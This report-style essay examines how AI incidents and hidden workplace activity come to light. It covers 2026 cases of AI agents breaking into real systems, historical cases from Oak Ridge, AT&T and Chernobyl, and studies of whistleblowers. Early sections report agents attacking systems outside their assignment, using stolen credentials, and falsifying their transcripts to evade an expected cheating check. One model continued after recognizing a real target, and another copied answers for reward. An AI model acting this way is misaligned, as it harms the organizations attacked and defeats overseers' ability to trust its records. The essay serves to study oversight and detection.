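- OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on September 10. It used an address meant for tips from the public.
- The agency's security staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed on September 15 that the portal had a security flaw.
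- The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about it nine days after the email.

OpenAI's security team learned of the break-in after 54 days. The company took another 29 days to tell anyone outside it, and the news took nine more to reach the top of the Australian government. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI attributed the 29 days to its need to validate and investigate the facts. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called both the delay and the use of a public mailbox unacceptable, and a government task force is examining whether anyone broke the law. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates the break-in to June 18 and its discovery to August 11. These dates differ from those in other accounts, probably because of time zones.

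Albanese also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which gives no dates.

| Incident | Event (2026) | Developer's discovery | Public disclosure | Who noticed first |
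|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 16 (Hugging Face), July 21 (OpenAI) | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 23 (Australian prime minister) | OpenAI |
| Anthropic models at three organizations | From April | July 24 | July 30 | Anthropic |
| Meta models in outside systems | | | By August 26 | |

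### More records than anyone can read

In each of the dated cases, the developer had records of what its agents were doing, but either nobody had looked at the relevant ones or the people who had seen part of the evidence did not realize what it meant.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on six days that two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent at OpenAI. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. About 1,200 of them had used the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs, many of them millions of tokens long. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes.

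A transcript of three million tokens contains a little over two million words, which would take about 150 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If all 1,300 transcripts were that long, a team of a hundred people would need about a year of full-time work to read them once, and the developer would run many more tests in that time.

The investigators therefore let AI agents do most of the reading, using roughly $400,000 in computing credits provided by OpenAI. The readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's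 code under an innocent description, and the reader's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR did not catch its readers lying but isn't confident that it would have noticed if they had.

Even choosing what to read was difficult. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for known signs of the break-in. A later search for traces of the message board found 1,196, some of which were in the first set. METR revised its account substantially as more material arrived. For example, it had thought that a word that kept appearing on the board was the name of a project phase, but learned on its third visit that the word was an agent's name. To search this way, someone has to know roughly what happened, and before the attack nobody at OpenAI had a reason to look for that message board in these runs.

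OpenAI already had programs that checked its models' written reasoning, but they focused on agents that wrote code for its own staff and monitored research runs like these less closely. OpenAI has since extended them and claims that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for, and METR did not check it. OpenAI now also expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false, a rule that might well have changed the outcome of the June 27 alarm.

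Developers can also draw the wrong conclusions from the numbers they do watch. Axios reports that in one training run OpenAI examined afterwards, an agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received full credit. OpenAI also had the reasoning from a training run that helped produce the main model in the attack, but it only reviewed that reasoning and graphed the unauthorized messages between agents after the attack. The overall rate of these messages had stayed about the same during training, but the rate of serious ones, such as those passing on data that OpenAI did not intend the agents to share, had risen sharply.

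### When the agent thinks it is in a test

Developers rely on tests because they cannot read everything a model does in use. A test is informative only if the model would behave the same way outside it. A model that recognizes a test may behave better during it, giving the developer too favorable an impression.

In all three of Anthropic's incidents, a model that was supposed to attack a practice target reached a real one. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that the target was real. According to IntelliNews, Claude Opus 4.7 also recognized that the system was real but carried on. Two incidents are too few to show which reaction is more typical, but they do show that a developer cannot assume either one. They also show that a transcript of a model attacking a practice target is little evidence of what the model would do if it noticed that the target was real.

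The instructions and software around a model also affect its behavior. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often its models compromise systems outside their assignment. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1% of the original level when the models ran with the instructions and tools that OpenAI gives its customers' coding agents. This is good news for customers if it holds up, but it also means that OpenAI's safety researchers could study the customer version thoroughly and still be surprised by the same model in a research run.

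The agents in the July tests expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated to get the answer, though METR understands that OpenAI had built no such check. Because of this expectation, they warned newcomers not to look at a leaked answer, so that it would not appear in their transcripts, and put a good deal of effort into ways of falsifying the record.

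Some of that effort succeeded, and about 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained a false record of at least one action. All the cases it found were small trials and easy to spot. METR saw no sign that an agent had erased evidence of its actions on a larger scale, but could not rule it out, partly because agents later gained wide access to OpenAI's systems. Investigators who rely on transcripts must now consider whether the agent altered them, which was not normally a concern with the logs of a failed web server.

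The agents' written reasoning in the scratchpad is still the best evidence available. Without it, METR could not have explained why agents joined an attack that they recognized as outside their assignment. The agents in July wrote frankly, but a developer cannot count on that from agents that also try to control what a reader will find. METR marked passages whose meaning it was unsure of, and many others made sense only to someone who had read much of the surrounding text. Outsiders have less evidence, because OpenAI allowed METR to publish only thirty excerpts verbatim.

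METR also could not run the main model to see whether it would repeat the behavior, because OpenAI had restricted access to it. The Decoder reports that METR estimates it could take weeks or months to find out why a model misbehaved, for instance by tracing the behavior to particular training runs.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

A cloud provider starts with less information than a developer because it deals with its customers' work from the outside. On August 6, 2025, the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The Guardian and its partner in the investigation, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine, estimated the recordings at about 8,000 terabytes, according to CTech's *Microsoft cuts off Israel's Unit 8200 from cloud services after surveillance revelations*. The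 unit had reportedly used the system since 2022, in a separate area of Azure set aside for it. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the army had used the calls to prepare airstrikes in Gaza, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026).

Most of the data was in the Netherlands. DutchNews.nl's *Israel used Microsoft's Dutch data centre for mass surveillance* (2025) identifies the site as a large Microsoft data center in Middenmeer, north of Amsterdam. According to leaked files it cites, Azure's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, the equivalent of about 200 million hours of audio. The audio figure is only a conversion from storage size. Backup files or video would take up the same space, and it is unclear how much of the total belonged to Unit 8200. A technician in Middenmeer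 who replaced a failed drive could not have told whether it held phone calls or spreadsheets.

Microsoft's managers had the contracts and the bills, but at first they did not learn much more. In May 2025, three months before the Guardian's report, the company said that an internal and an external review had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI to harm people in Gaza. Microsoft also says that nobody told its chief executive, Satya Nadella, what kind of data the unit planned to store.

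Some people at Microsoft may have known more. According to The Decoder, the Israeli newspaper Globes reported in 2026 that Microsoft had investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about how the defense ministry used Microsoft's systems. The Guardian reported that investigators also looked into whether Israeli employees felt torn between Microsoft and the military. If headquarters had relied on those employees for its first review, the review's accuracy depended on what they were able and willing to tell it. Microsoft has published no finding on this. The head of the subsidiary left in May 2026, and several other managers reportedly left too.

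The second review began within two weeks of the Guardian's report. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling, and investigators examined financial statements, contracts, internal correspondence and other company records. They did not open the ministry's files. Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure* quotes Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, giving privacy as the reason: "we do not access our customers' content in this type of investigation". Microsoft thus chose to respect the separation between a cloud provider and its customers' data. Whether its engineers could have read the files would depend on who held the encryption keys.

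On September 25, 2025, Smith announced that Microsoft's business records supported parts of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. On that basis, Microsoft disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit within the ministry. DutchNews.nl wrote that Smith had admitted that the army used the Dutch site for mass surveillance, but his statement was narrower. The records could show how much storage the ministry used and which services it paid for. The public still has only the Guardian's sources and the leaked documents as evidence of what the files contained.

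The Israeli army and the defense ministry did not respond to CTech's requests for comment. Microsoft says it gave the ministry a chance to show that it had used the services within the rules, but has not said what the ministry replied. Globes argued that cutting off the storage could harm Israel's security, because monitoring calls helps uncover planned attacks. Some Microsoft employees had protested for months against the company's work for Israel and at one point occupied Smith's office. Two of those who occupied it lost their jobs.

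Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company's final account from 2026, leaves the findings unchanged and announces five areas of work. They include stricter reviews before Microsoft signs national security contracts, an anonymous channel for employees to report misuse, and a closer look at how the company manages employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States. A clearance can allow a local employee to learn what a government customer is doing, but the need-to-know rule can forbid the employee to tell a manager abroad, so a company's headquarters can know as little as its guards.

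Microsoft did know what the ministry wanted in one case. In the weeks after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, it gave the Israeli government limited emergency help to rescue hostages. It approved some requests and refused others, so someone must have considered what each request was for. Under an ordinary cloud contract, the customer can add storage without explaining why.

Microsoft could end its own role in the surveillance but probably could not stop it. The Guardian later reported that the data appeared to have left the Netherlands, and its sources said Unit 8200 planned to move it to Amazon's cloud.

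### Incidents that nobody has found

All of these cases became known because somebody noticed something. Where a company has published dates, its cases allow fairly good estimates of how long it took to find out. But the cases can't be used to estimate how many incidents no company noticed. If an agent breaks into a system and neither the agent's developer nor the victim notices, there is no delay to measure.

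Victims do not seem to detect intrusions reliably. We know whether the victim detected the intrusion in four cases. Hugging Face did, but Services Australia and the two organizations that Anthropic reached did not. Hugging Face also faced by far the largest attack, and its business is AI. A small company is much less likely to notice a single agent that is in its systems for a few minutes.

Anthropic's review comes closest to providing a rate, with six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. But these were all cybersecurity tests, in which models deliberately attack targets and run without some of their usual safeguards, so the figure is a poor guide to how an agent that books flights would behave. It may also be too low. The reviewers searched specifically for evidence that models had reached outside systems, according to Fortune (2026), and any search misses some cases.

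The cluster of disclosures in the summer and autumn of 2026 partly reflects more searching, so it does not prove that agents had become worse. Anthropic looked because OpenAI had announced an incident. OpenAI reviewed billions of runs after the Hugging Face attack and found the Medicare break-in. The week before the break-in became public, OpenAI had disclosed six other cases of agents misbehaving. More capable models may well have caused more incidents, but more searching would have produced more reports even if they had not. What is known about cloud customers also depends on how it is discovered. Unit 8200's use of Azure came to light through leaked documents and people who talked, and a customer with more discreet staff would probably have kept access to its storage.

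A company may have reported no incidents because it had none or because it hasn't searched its records. If a manager tells a worried technician that the company would know if something were wrong, the technician could reasonably ask who last checked and what they were looking for.

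## Four cases from outside AI of staff who did or did not learn what their workplace was doing

AI data centers are too new for anyone to have written a history of what their workers found out, but such histories exist for some older workplaces that were secret or dangerous. A telephone technician in San Francisco and a night guard in Zurich each discovered something that nobody had meant to show them. Thousands of women at a uranium plant in Tennessee and the control-room staff at Chernobyl watched instruments every shift without learning the most important fact about their work. The women learned it only after the atomic bomb was dropped on Hiroshima, and the Chernobyl staff only after their reactor exploded.

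### The Calutron Girls at Oak Ridge

Between 1943 and 1945, the Tennessee Eastman Company recruited about 10,000 local women to run machines called calutrons at Y-12, a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Most had no more than a high school education, and they trained for three weeks. A calutron separates two kinds of uranium atom that differ in mass by about 1%. It gives the atoms an electric charge and sends them through a magnetic field in a vacuum. The heavier atoms follow a slightly wider curve, so the two kinds land in different places. The lighter kind, uranium-235, makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium, and the US Army needed it for an atomic bomb.

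The operators sat on high stools in front of a panel of gauges for eight-hour shifts, writing down readings and turning knobs to keep the needles where they should be. Nobody explained the letters on the knobs, but the women learned rules for them, such as that raising the M and G voltages would send "Product" to the E box. If they couldn't get a needle back under control, they called someone. They were unlikely to recognize the product by its quantity, because the plant's 1,152 calutrons produced only about 64 kilograms of uranium-235 in two years, less than 60 grams per machine.

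Gladys Owens, one of the operators, remembered a manager saying that the company could train them but "cannot tell you what you are doing". He added only that if the enemy got there first, God have mercy on them. From this the operators knew that the work was for the war and mattered a great deal. The need-to-know rule also applied to senior officials. In July 1943, an officer brought the governor of Tennessee a proclamation making the site a military exclusion area. The governor complained that nobody had told him what the place was for and tore up the proclamation.

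How much the women guessed depended on what they already knew. Wynona Arrington Butner and others with some training in chemistry guessed that the Product was among the heaviest elements. A physicist could have inferred more from the dosimeters that operators wore and checked every day to see how much radiation they had absorbed. Somebody let slip to Willie Baker that they were building a bomb, but this didn't help her because she had no idea what an atomic bomb was.

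The women ran the machines better than people who understood them. Kenneth Nichols, the army engineer in charge of the district, compared production figures and found that the women were getting more out of the calutrons than the scientists at Ernest Lawrence's laboratory in California, which had its own. Lawrence agreed to a week-long race and lost. His scientists kept stopping to investigate small movements of the dials. An employer who wants steady output may therefore have a reason besides secrecy not to explain the work.

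The plant replaced women who were too curious, and security staff searched cars and read letters. Workers heard that people who talked had disappeared, and one story was that a young woman had died of poisoned moonshine. That story may well be false, but it helps explain why few people asked questions. On August 6, 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima, someone came to the plant and dormitories and told the women they had helped make the bomb. Ruth Huddleston was glad at the time, because the end of the war would bring her boyfriend home. She thought more people would probably have died without the bomb, but her part in it still bothered her in old age.

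### Mark Klein and the locked room

Mark Klein worked for the telephone company AT&T for 22 years. In late 2002, he and his colleagues heard about a new installation at a nearby office. Then the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, came to Klein's own office to interview a technician. Klein told Democracy Now! that only this man, whom the NSA had cleared, could work in the new room. According to E-Commerce Times' *AT&T Tech Paints Stark Picture of NSA Telecom Spying*, managers announced the visit by e-mail and said the NSA wanted the man for a "special job". Klein therefore knew the NSA was involved before he learned what the room contained.

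In January 2003, AT&T technician Mark Klein toured the company's building on Folsom Street in San Francisco and saw Room 641A under construction on the sixth floor. It measured 24 by 48 feet. Later that year, AT&T moved him to the building and put him in charge of the internet equipment on the seventh floor. Boing Boing's *How a retired technician handed EFF the proof of NSA mass spying* (2026) describes cables that ran from there down to Room 641A, which employees could enter only with an NSA clearance.

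Klein did not need to enter the locked room, because his job included connecting circuits to a "splitter" cabinet outside it. A splitter divides the light in an optical fibre into two weaker beams, each carrying all the data. One beam continued to its destination and the other went to the locked room.

Klein also used three internal AT&T documents. Truthdig's *Blockbuster Report* lists them as a wiring manual from December 2002 and two test procedures from January 2003. He learned from them that the split circuits included those connecting AT&T's internet service to other companies' networks. One document listed the equipment in the room, including a Narus STA 6400. In a statement quoted in HuffPost's *NSA Surveillance*, Klein said that intelligence agencies in particular used this machine because it could search large amounts of data for targets chosen in advance.

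Nobody told Klein what the room was for or that it was secret, as he pointed out to a federal court through his lawyers in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Mark Klein* (Klein, 2006). He concluded that the government was copying all the e-mails, phone calls and web browsing that went through the facility, and that this broke the law.

The wiring supported the first conclusion much better than the second. Klein could trace a copy of the data to the door of the room, but he could not see what the NSA kept or whether a court had approved the access. The brief calls the access unconstitutional "if no warrant has been obtained", and relies on recent statements by members of Congress to claim that there was none.

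Two experts later supported Klein's reading of the equipment. EFF's *Intercepting Communications at AT&T Folsom Street Facility* summarizes the testimony of Klein and J. Scott Marcus, a former adviser to the US communications regulator, and describes the equipment as well suited to capturing and analyzing large volumes of data. In *Brian Reid Declaration*, Reid (2018) reviewed the documents for the people suing the government and found it very likely that the splitters had copied their communications. His finding covered only the links that had splitters, so it was somewhat narrower than Boing Boing's claim about "every byte" passing through the building.

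Klein had retired by the time he took his documents to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organization. EFF dates his visit to January 20, 2006. He had known about the splitters since 2003, but he could not see from the seventh floor that the NSA was tapping American telecommunications without warrants. He learned that only when newspapers reported it in December 2005.

EFF used the documents in a lawsuit against AT&T. The company's lawyers asked the court to keep material in the case sealed, as the *Declaration of Bruce A. Ericson in Support of Sealing Documents* shows. The Justice Department had at least four days to examine Klein's material and did not object to EFF's filing it under seal. In May 2006, Wired published his statement with excerpts from the documents. Klein, who was retired and had no job to lose, later went to Washington to argue against legal immunity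 for telephone companies that had helped the NSA, but Congress granted it in 2008.

### Christoph Meili and the shredding room

Christoph Meili was a 28-year-old night watchman at the Union Bank of Switzerland (UBS) in Zurich. On his rounds one night in January 1997, he found two large wheeled bins full of books and papers in the shredding room. *Swiss Bank's Discarded Files Saved by Night Watchman* (Andrews, 1997) describes ledgers written in fountain pen, decades-old contracts, and lists of mortgaged buildings in German cities in the 1930s and 1940s. Meili noticed dates such as 1933 and 1937, and street names in Berlin.

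Nobody had told the guard about the papers, and he didn't need to know about them to do his rounds. He had read in the newspapers about the dispute over Swiss banks and the Nazis, in which families of murdered Jews accused the banks of obstructing the search for their relatives' accounts, but he had given it little thought. What he had read was still enough for him to recognize the papers as historical material, and the shredder next to them left little doubt that the bank was going to destroy them.

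Meili decided within 15 minutes and took an armful of papers. He did not know any Jews, so he first called the Israeli embassy in Bern, which told him to drive over or mail the documents. He then found a Jewish community center in Zurich. Its president visited him at home and warned him that he would probably lose his job if he went public. His father was against it and his wife was worried, but he went ahead.

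UBS admitted a "deplorable mistake" and said it might have broken a new Swiss law protecting such records. It had already shredded hundreds of pounds of documents. The bank's historian had reviewed them and decided they were unrelated to the Holocaust debate, but he had kept no list of what the bank destroyed, and UBS suspended him. Meili lost his job, and the police investigated him. A letter from the US Senate's banking committee, printed in the Congressional Record (1997), describes the case against him as a possible violation of bank secrecy. JTA reports that he told the committee in May that he had received hundreds of threats, including one to kidnap his children. Later that year, the United States gave the family permanent residency.

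What Meili had saved is less clear. The papers came from a bank that had done extensive business with Nazi Germany and had become part of UBS in 1945. UBS said that most of them concerned property maintenance and had nothing to do with dormant accounts, according to J. Weekly. The Independent reported that they might relate to property that Jews had sold under the Nazis, and Business Standard mentions records of Berlin auctions, some of them possibly forced. The Nation's *Saving History From the Shredder* describes the papers as records of property seized from Holocaust victims and credits Meili with preparing the way for the banks' later $1.2 billion settlement. The banks were already under heavy pressure before he found the bins, so it is hard to measure how much he contributed to the settlement. He had good reason to stop the shredding, but he could not have known in 15 minutes what the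 papers would prove.

### The control room at Chernobyl

The operators of Unit 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in the Soviet Union knew what their workplace was for, but they did not know that the emergency stop could increase the reactor's power.

The most detailed account is the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7. Safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency wrote it, and it includes an investigation by a Soviet state commission. Operators control a reactor with rods that absorb neutrons, the particles that keep the chain reaction going. To stop the reaction, they push the rods in. At Chernobyl, most rods had a length of graphite attached below the absorbing part, and this caused the trouble:

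1. When a rod was fully out, its graphite hung in the middle of the core, with 1.25 meters of water above and below it.
2. When the rod started to come down, the graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the channel.
3. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water does, so the reaction at the bottom of the core sped up before the absorbing part arrived.
4. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in, which was too slow to make up for the bad start.

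The danger depended on how many rods were already partly in the core, which engineers expressed as a margin counted in standard rods. According to calculations made after the accident, with a margin of about 30, the emergency stop slowed the reaction strongly. With a margin of 15, it had only a weak effect for the first six seconds, and with a margin of 7, it sped up the reaction for the first eight seconds.

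About 4,000 measuring points fed the plant's computer, but the computer was about 50 meters from the control desk and took 10–15 minutes to calculate the margin. At low power, the detectors inside the core were of no use, and those outside could not show whether the reaction was stronger at the top or the bottom of the core. The Soviet commission wrote that an operator then had to work "blindly". It also found that during the final test, no reading gave the operators a reason to act before somebody pressed the emergency button.

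The plant's rules told the operators to keep a margin of at least 15 rods. The operators thought they needed it to spread the power evenly through the core, and the rules did not explain that the emergency stop depended on it. The designers knew about the problem, which startup tests had revealed in late 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's own Unit 4. The chief design engineer informed the other plants with reactors of this type and said he would change the design, but he did not. The plants did not add the precautions he suggested to their operating instructions, so the warning did not reach the operators. The IAEA's advisers concluded that "apparently the matter was forgotten".

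It is hard to say what the operators inferred on the night of April 26, 1986. They were testing whether a turbine could keep the cooling pumps running as it slowed down. The reactor's power had dropped almost to nothing, and they pulled out more rods to raise it. They reached only 200 megawatts instead of the planned 700, but decided to go ahead. The test began at 1:23:04. A later calculation at the Smolensk nuclear plant, based on the computer's recorded data, put the margin at 8 rods about half a minute before the test began, but nobody in the control room had that figure. At 1:23:40, an operator pressed the emergency button. The commission could not establish why, but the operator presumably expected it to stop the reactor. Calculations suggest that the power increased by a factor of several tens in about five seconds. The IAEA's advisers think the rods probably played a decisive part.

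When Soviet experts presented the accident in Vienna in 1986, they blamed the operators and did not mention the defect in the rods. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the IAEA's first report adopted their account. Anatoly Dyatlov, the senior officer on duty that night, served four years in prison. In *How it was*, Dyatlov (1991) blamed the accident entirely on the design. INSAG-7 took a position between the two. It withdrew several accusations, such as the claim that the rules forbade running below 700 megawatts, but confirmed that the staff had let the margin stay too low for hours and severely criticized them for changing the test on the spot. After the accident, engineers put a display of the margin in the control room and developed an emergency system that inserts its rods in 2.5 seconds.

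### What Klein and Meili had to go on

Three of these cases concern the purpose of the work, which corresponds to question 3 at an AI facility. Klein and Meili knew enough about that purpose to act, but the women at Oak Ridge did not. The Chernobyl operators knew their plant's purpose and owner but lacked a fact about how the system would behave, which corresponds to question 4.

| | Oak Ridge | Klein | Meili | Chernobyl |
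|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Letters on knobs | Wiring manual, test procedures, equipment list | Ledgers and contracts | Rules that left out the hazard |
| Physical setup | Gauges only | A cable into a locked room | Bins next to a shredder | Gauges that could not show the hazard |
| Earlier knowledge | Chemistry, in a few cases | 22 years at AT&T | Newspaper reports | Training that left out the hazard |

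Klein needed the manual, his experience and the e-mails about the NSA. Without the manual, the splitter would have looked like any other cabinet, and he might not have understood the manual without his experience. If his managers had described the NSA visitor as a contractor, Klein could still have traced the cable to the locked room, but he would have had to guess who was at the other end.

Meili needed much less expert knowledge because he could read his evidence. Almost any adult in Europe would recognize the significance of a street in Berlin and the year 1937. Expert knowledge also doesn't guarantee the right answer. The bank's historian knew far more about old records than Meili did and still let hundreds of pounds of them be shredded.

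### The same conditions at an AI facility

Hardware technicians at an AI facility also have access to wiring and to documents such as tickets and cable plans, and some know networks as well as Klein did. A technician who connects a customer's cage to another organization's equipment could discover a link between the two that neither has announced. That would partly answer question 3, and it is probably the most realistic way for site staff to learn something important about a customer.

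Klein would still find it harder today to work out what the room was for. The analyzer on his equipment list had a narrow use, so its name told him a lot about the room. AI servers have many uses, so a worker who saw a list of them would mostly learn the answer to question 2. A cloud administrator can also copy data by changing a software setting, without anyone plugging in a cable.

Evidence like Meili's is rare in a data hall. Drives look much the same, encryption often hides their contents, and operators routinely destroy old ones, so a guard learns nothing from seeing a bin of drives on its way to the shredder. A guard at a developer's offices has a better chance, because people leave notes on whiteboards, papers in printers and screens unlocked. That guard could happen to learn a project's purpose or find a report about a model's behavior. But nobody can rely on such accidents, and a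 few lines on a whiteboard are much easier to misunderstand than a ledger from 1937.

None of the four cases shows a worker discovering from ordinary readings how a system would behave. At Chernobyl, startup tests of the reactor revealed the hazard more than two years before the accident. Developers also need tests and records to learn how a model behaves, so site staff, however experienced, will usually know the answer to question 4 only if someone tells them. Even the people who run a system may not hear about its behavior in time, as happened to OpenAI's incident leaders with the agents' message board.

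### The workers nobody wrote about

Klein and Meili are famous because they understood something, acted on it and turned out to be at least partly right. Workers who understood and kept quiet left few records, and so did workers whose suspicions were wrong. The recorded cases therefore make it look as if suspicious workers are usually right.

Suppose that 1,000 technicians at different companies work near a locked room. Fifty of them suspect illegal spying, but only five are right, and one of those five takes documents to a lawyer. A historian who later looks for such cases will find only that technician, whose suspicion was correct, and will miss the 45 who were wrong and the four who were right but said nothing. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

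All four cases contain traces of such people. Klein was connecting a difficult circuit with a technician in the eastern United States when he learned that splitters were going into AT&T buildings in other cities. Other technicians must have installed those, and some of them probably handled the same kind of paperwork. They may have drawn the same conclusion as Klein and kept it to themselves, or they may have thought they were installing an ordinary monitoring system. At UBS, others filled the bins and ran the shredder before Meili came by, and it is not known whether any of them looked at the dates.

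We know what the women at Oak Ridge guessed mainly from interviews they gave decades later, long after they learned what the site was for. By then, they could easily have remembered a vague suspicion as a good guess. Most of the wrong guesses have been lost, except for the governor's. He thought the site was "an experiment in socialism", a government welfare project that used the war as an excuse. People remember his guess because he was the governor and tore up an army proclamation, but they would probably have forgotten the same guess from an operator.

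There are also few records of what staff did not know, unless their ignorance ended in disaster. The Soviet commission noted that an automatic cut in power could have brought a reactor of this type into a similar state within about an hour, without any mistake by the staff. Crews at other plants worked with the same kind of rods for years, but their reactors did not explode, so no commission reconstructed what they had known about the emergency button.

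## Who reports wrongdoing, and what a whole workforce could reveal

A whistleblower is someone who reports wrongdoing by an organization, usually their own employer. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied 30 whistleblowers to find out who comes forward and what they lose by doing so. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. One of the 30 whistleblowers is Christoph Meili, the night guard in Zurich.

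### Thirty whistleblowers

Beri and Baker drew the cases at random from two public lists of well-known whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, a Washington organization that works with whistleblowers. They spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each case, trying to fill in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic work. Where they could not establish a fact in every case, they gave a range, counting all the unclear cases as "no" for the lower figure and as "yes" for the upper.

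| | Share of the 30 |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organization they reported | 90–93% |
| Knew the general nature and extent of the wrongdoing | At least 90% |
| Made their first report inside the organization | 50% |
| Made their last report outside it | At least 83% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Suffered harm to their career | 43–57% |
| Gained in their career | 17–30% |

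Roughly 80% of the insiders were mid-level employees or executives. Executives alone made up at least a third of the whole sample.

These percentages cover only famous whistleblowers so, as with Klein and Meili, they leave out people who kept quiet or were ignored. Beri and Baker think the anonymity figure is too low for whistleblowers in general, because an anonymous whistleblower makes a poorer news story. The retaliation figures may be too high, since a dismissal is more likely to make the news. The share of insiders may also be unrepresentative. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets and pays rewards for useful tips, found that 62% of its whistleblowers were insiders.

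The most discouraging number for site staff is the share of whistleblowers who knew the general nature and extent of the wrongdoing. A guard or technician at an AI facility rarely learns that much. People who know only a fragment may seldom report it, or their reports may seldom achieve enough to get them listed as notable whistleblowers.

### Why so few of them were junior

If about 80% of the insiders were mid-level or above, only five or six were more junior or of unknown rank. The gap in reporting rates could be large. Suppose a company has 8,000 junior employees and 2,000 more senior ones, and two of the junior employees and eight of the senior ones report wrongdoing. That is one in 4,000 junior employees and one in 250 senior ones, so a senior employee is 16 times as likely to report.

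Junior staff may know less. If senior employees in this invented company were also 16 times as likely to find out about wrongdoing, the two groups would be equally willing to report what they knew. Beri and Baker give a similar explanation for the many executives in their sample, who presumably had the most access to information.

Junior staff may also have less protection, especially if a contractor employs them. A company that wants a guard off its site may only have to ask the security vendor for a replacement, and the guard may never learn why. Their access to internal reporting may be more limited too. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), part of a questionnaire for AI companies, asks whether former employees and contractors have fewer places to report to, fewer issues they may report or weaker protection against retaliation.

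A manager who hears from a guard that something is wrong with an AI model can easily assume the guard has misunderstood. If the matter ends there, the guard does not become a notable whistleblower and could not have entered the sample. Even among the 30 who did report, doubt that anyone would act was a deterrent for between 40% and 83%.

The study cannot show how much each of these causes contributes, because that would require knowing about junior employees who discovered wrongdoing and said nothing. Beri and Baker made notes on colleagues who kept silent, but found the information too sparse and imprecise to publish.

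### What AI workers think of their internal channels

Many people try to solve the problem inside the company before they go to anyone else. Three-quarters of those who received an SEC whistleblower award had done so, according to the agency's 2021 report, which *AI Companies* by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) cites. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns about AI, interviewed current and former employees and contractors of leading AI developers. A large share did not know about or did not understand their company's internal reporting system.

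Some people who knew about the reporting procedures did not trust them. One felt uncomfortable even asking about them. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using them, rather than dismissal. At least one former insider told AIWI that managers automatically learned when someone took a training course on reporting. AIWI campaigns for better reporting systems and gives no percentages for these interviews, so its findings are more useful for learning what people fear than for estimating how many fear it.

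Mousicos (2026) reports in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* that 82% of AI workers surveyed by Movchan Agency had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. When asked why, 42% mentioned the fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% the fear of losing equity. The 82% is weak evidence of silence about danger, because the question also covered concerns about a model's capability or accuracy, such as an exaggerated sales claim.

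HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* describes a survey of 2,400 executives and employees at companies in general. Three in ten employees did not feel safe reporting harmful or unethical AI behavior internally, while 90% of executives believed that employees were comfortable raising concerns about AI. Executives could easily make this mistake if they judge an internal reporting channel by how few complaints it receives. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* describes a similar problem among engineers who spoke to Alessia Vlasceanu, a computer scientist. They understood the ethical problems and cared about them, but said that raising concerns could hurt them professionally.

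It is much less clear whether guards, facility engineers and hardware technicians know about or trust these channels. AIWI interviewed some contractors but does not say whether any worked in a data center. AIWI and Coventry University have also been running an anonymous survey about barriers to speaking up, which was still open in June 2026. It invites employees of six developers, which leaves out guards employed by vendors.

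Site staff probably have different worries from researchers. A contracted guard is unlikely to hold equity, and being blacklisted by AI companies would matter less to someone who could guard a warehouse instead. But the guard's nearest internal channel is a supervisor at the vendor, who knows no more about the AI system and doesn't want to upset a client. The developer may have its own hotline, but AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* reports that five of the six companies it examined had not published their whistleblowing policies when the campaign began in 2025. A contractor at one of those five could not check beforehand whether the policy covered contractors. AIWI's *AI labs' internal channels* reviewed what seven developers had disclosed and found wide differences in what people could report, how far the company protected them and how independent the reviewers were.

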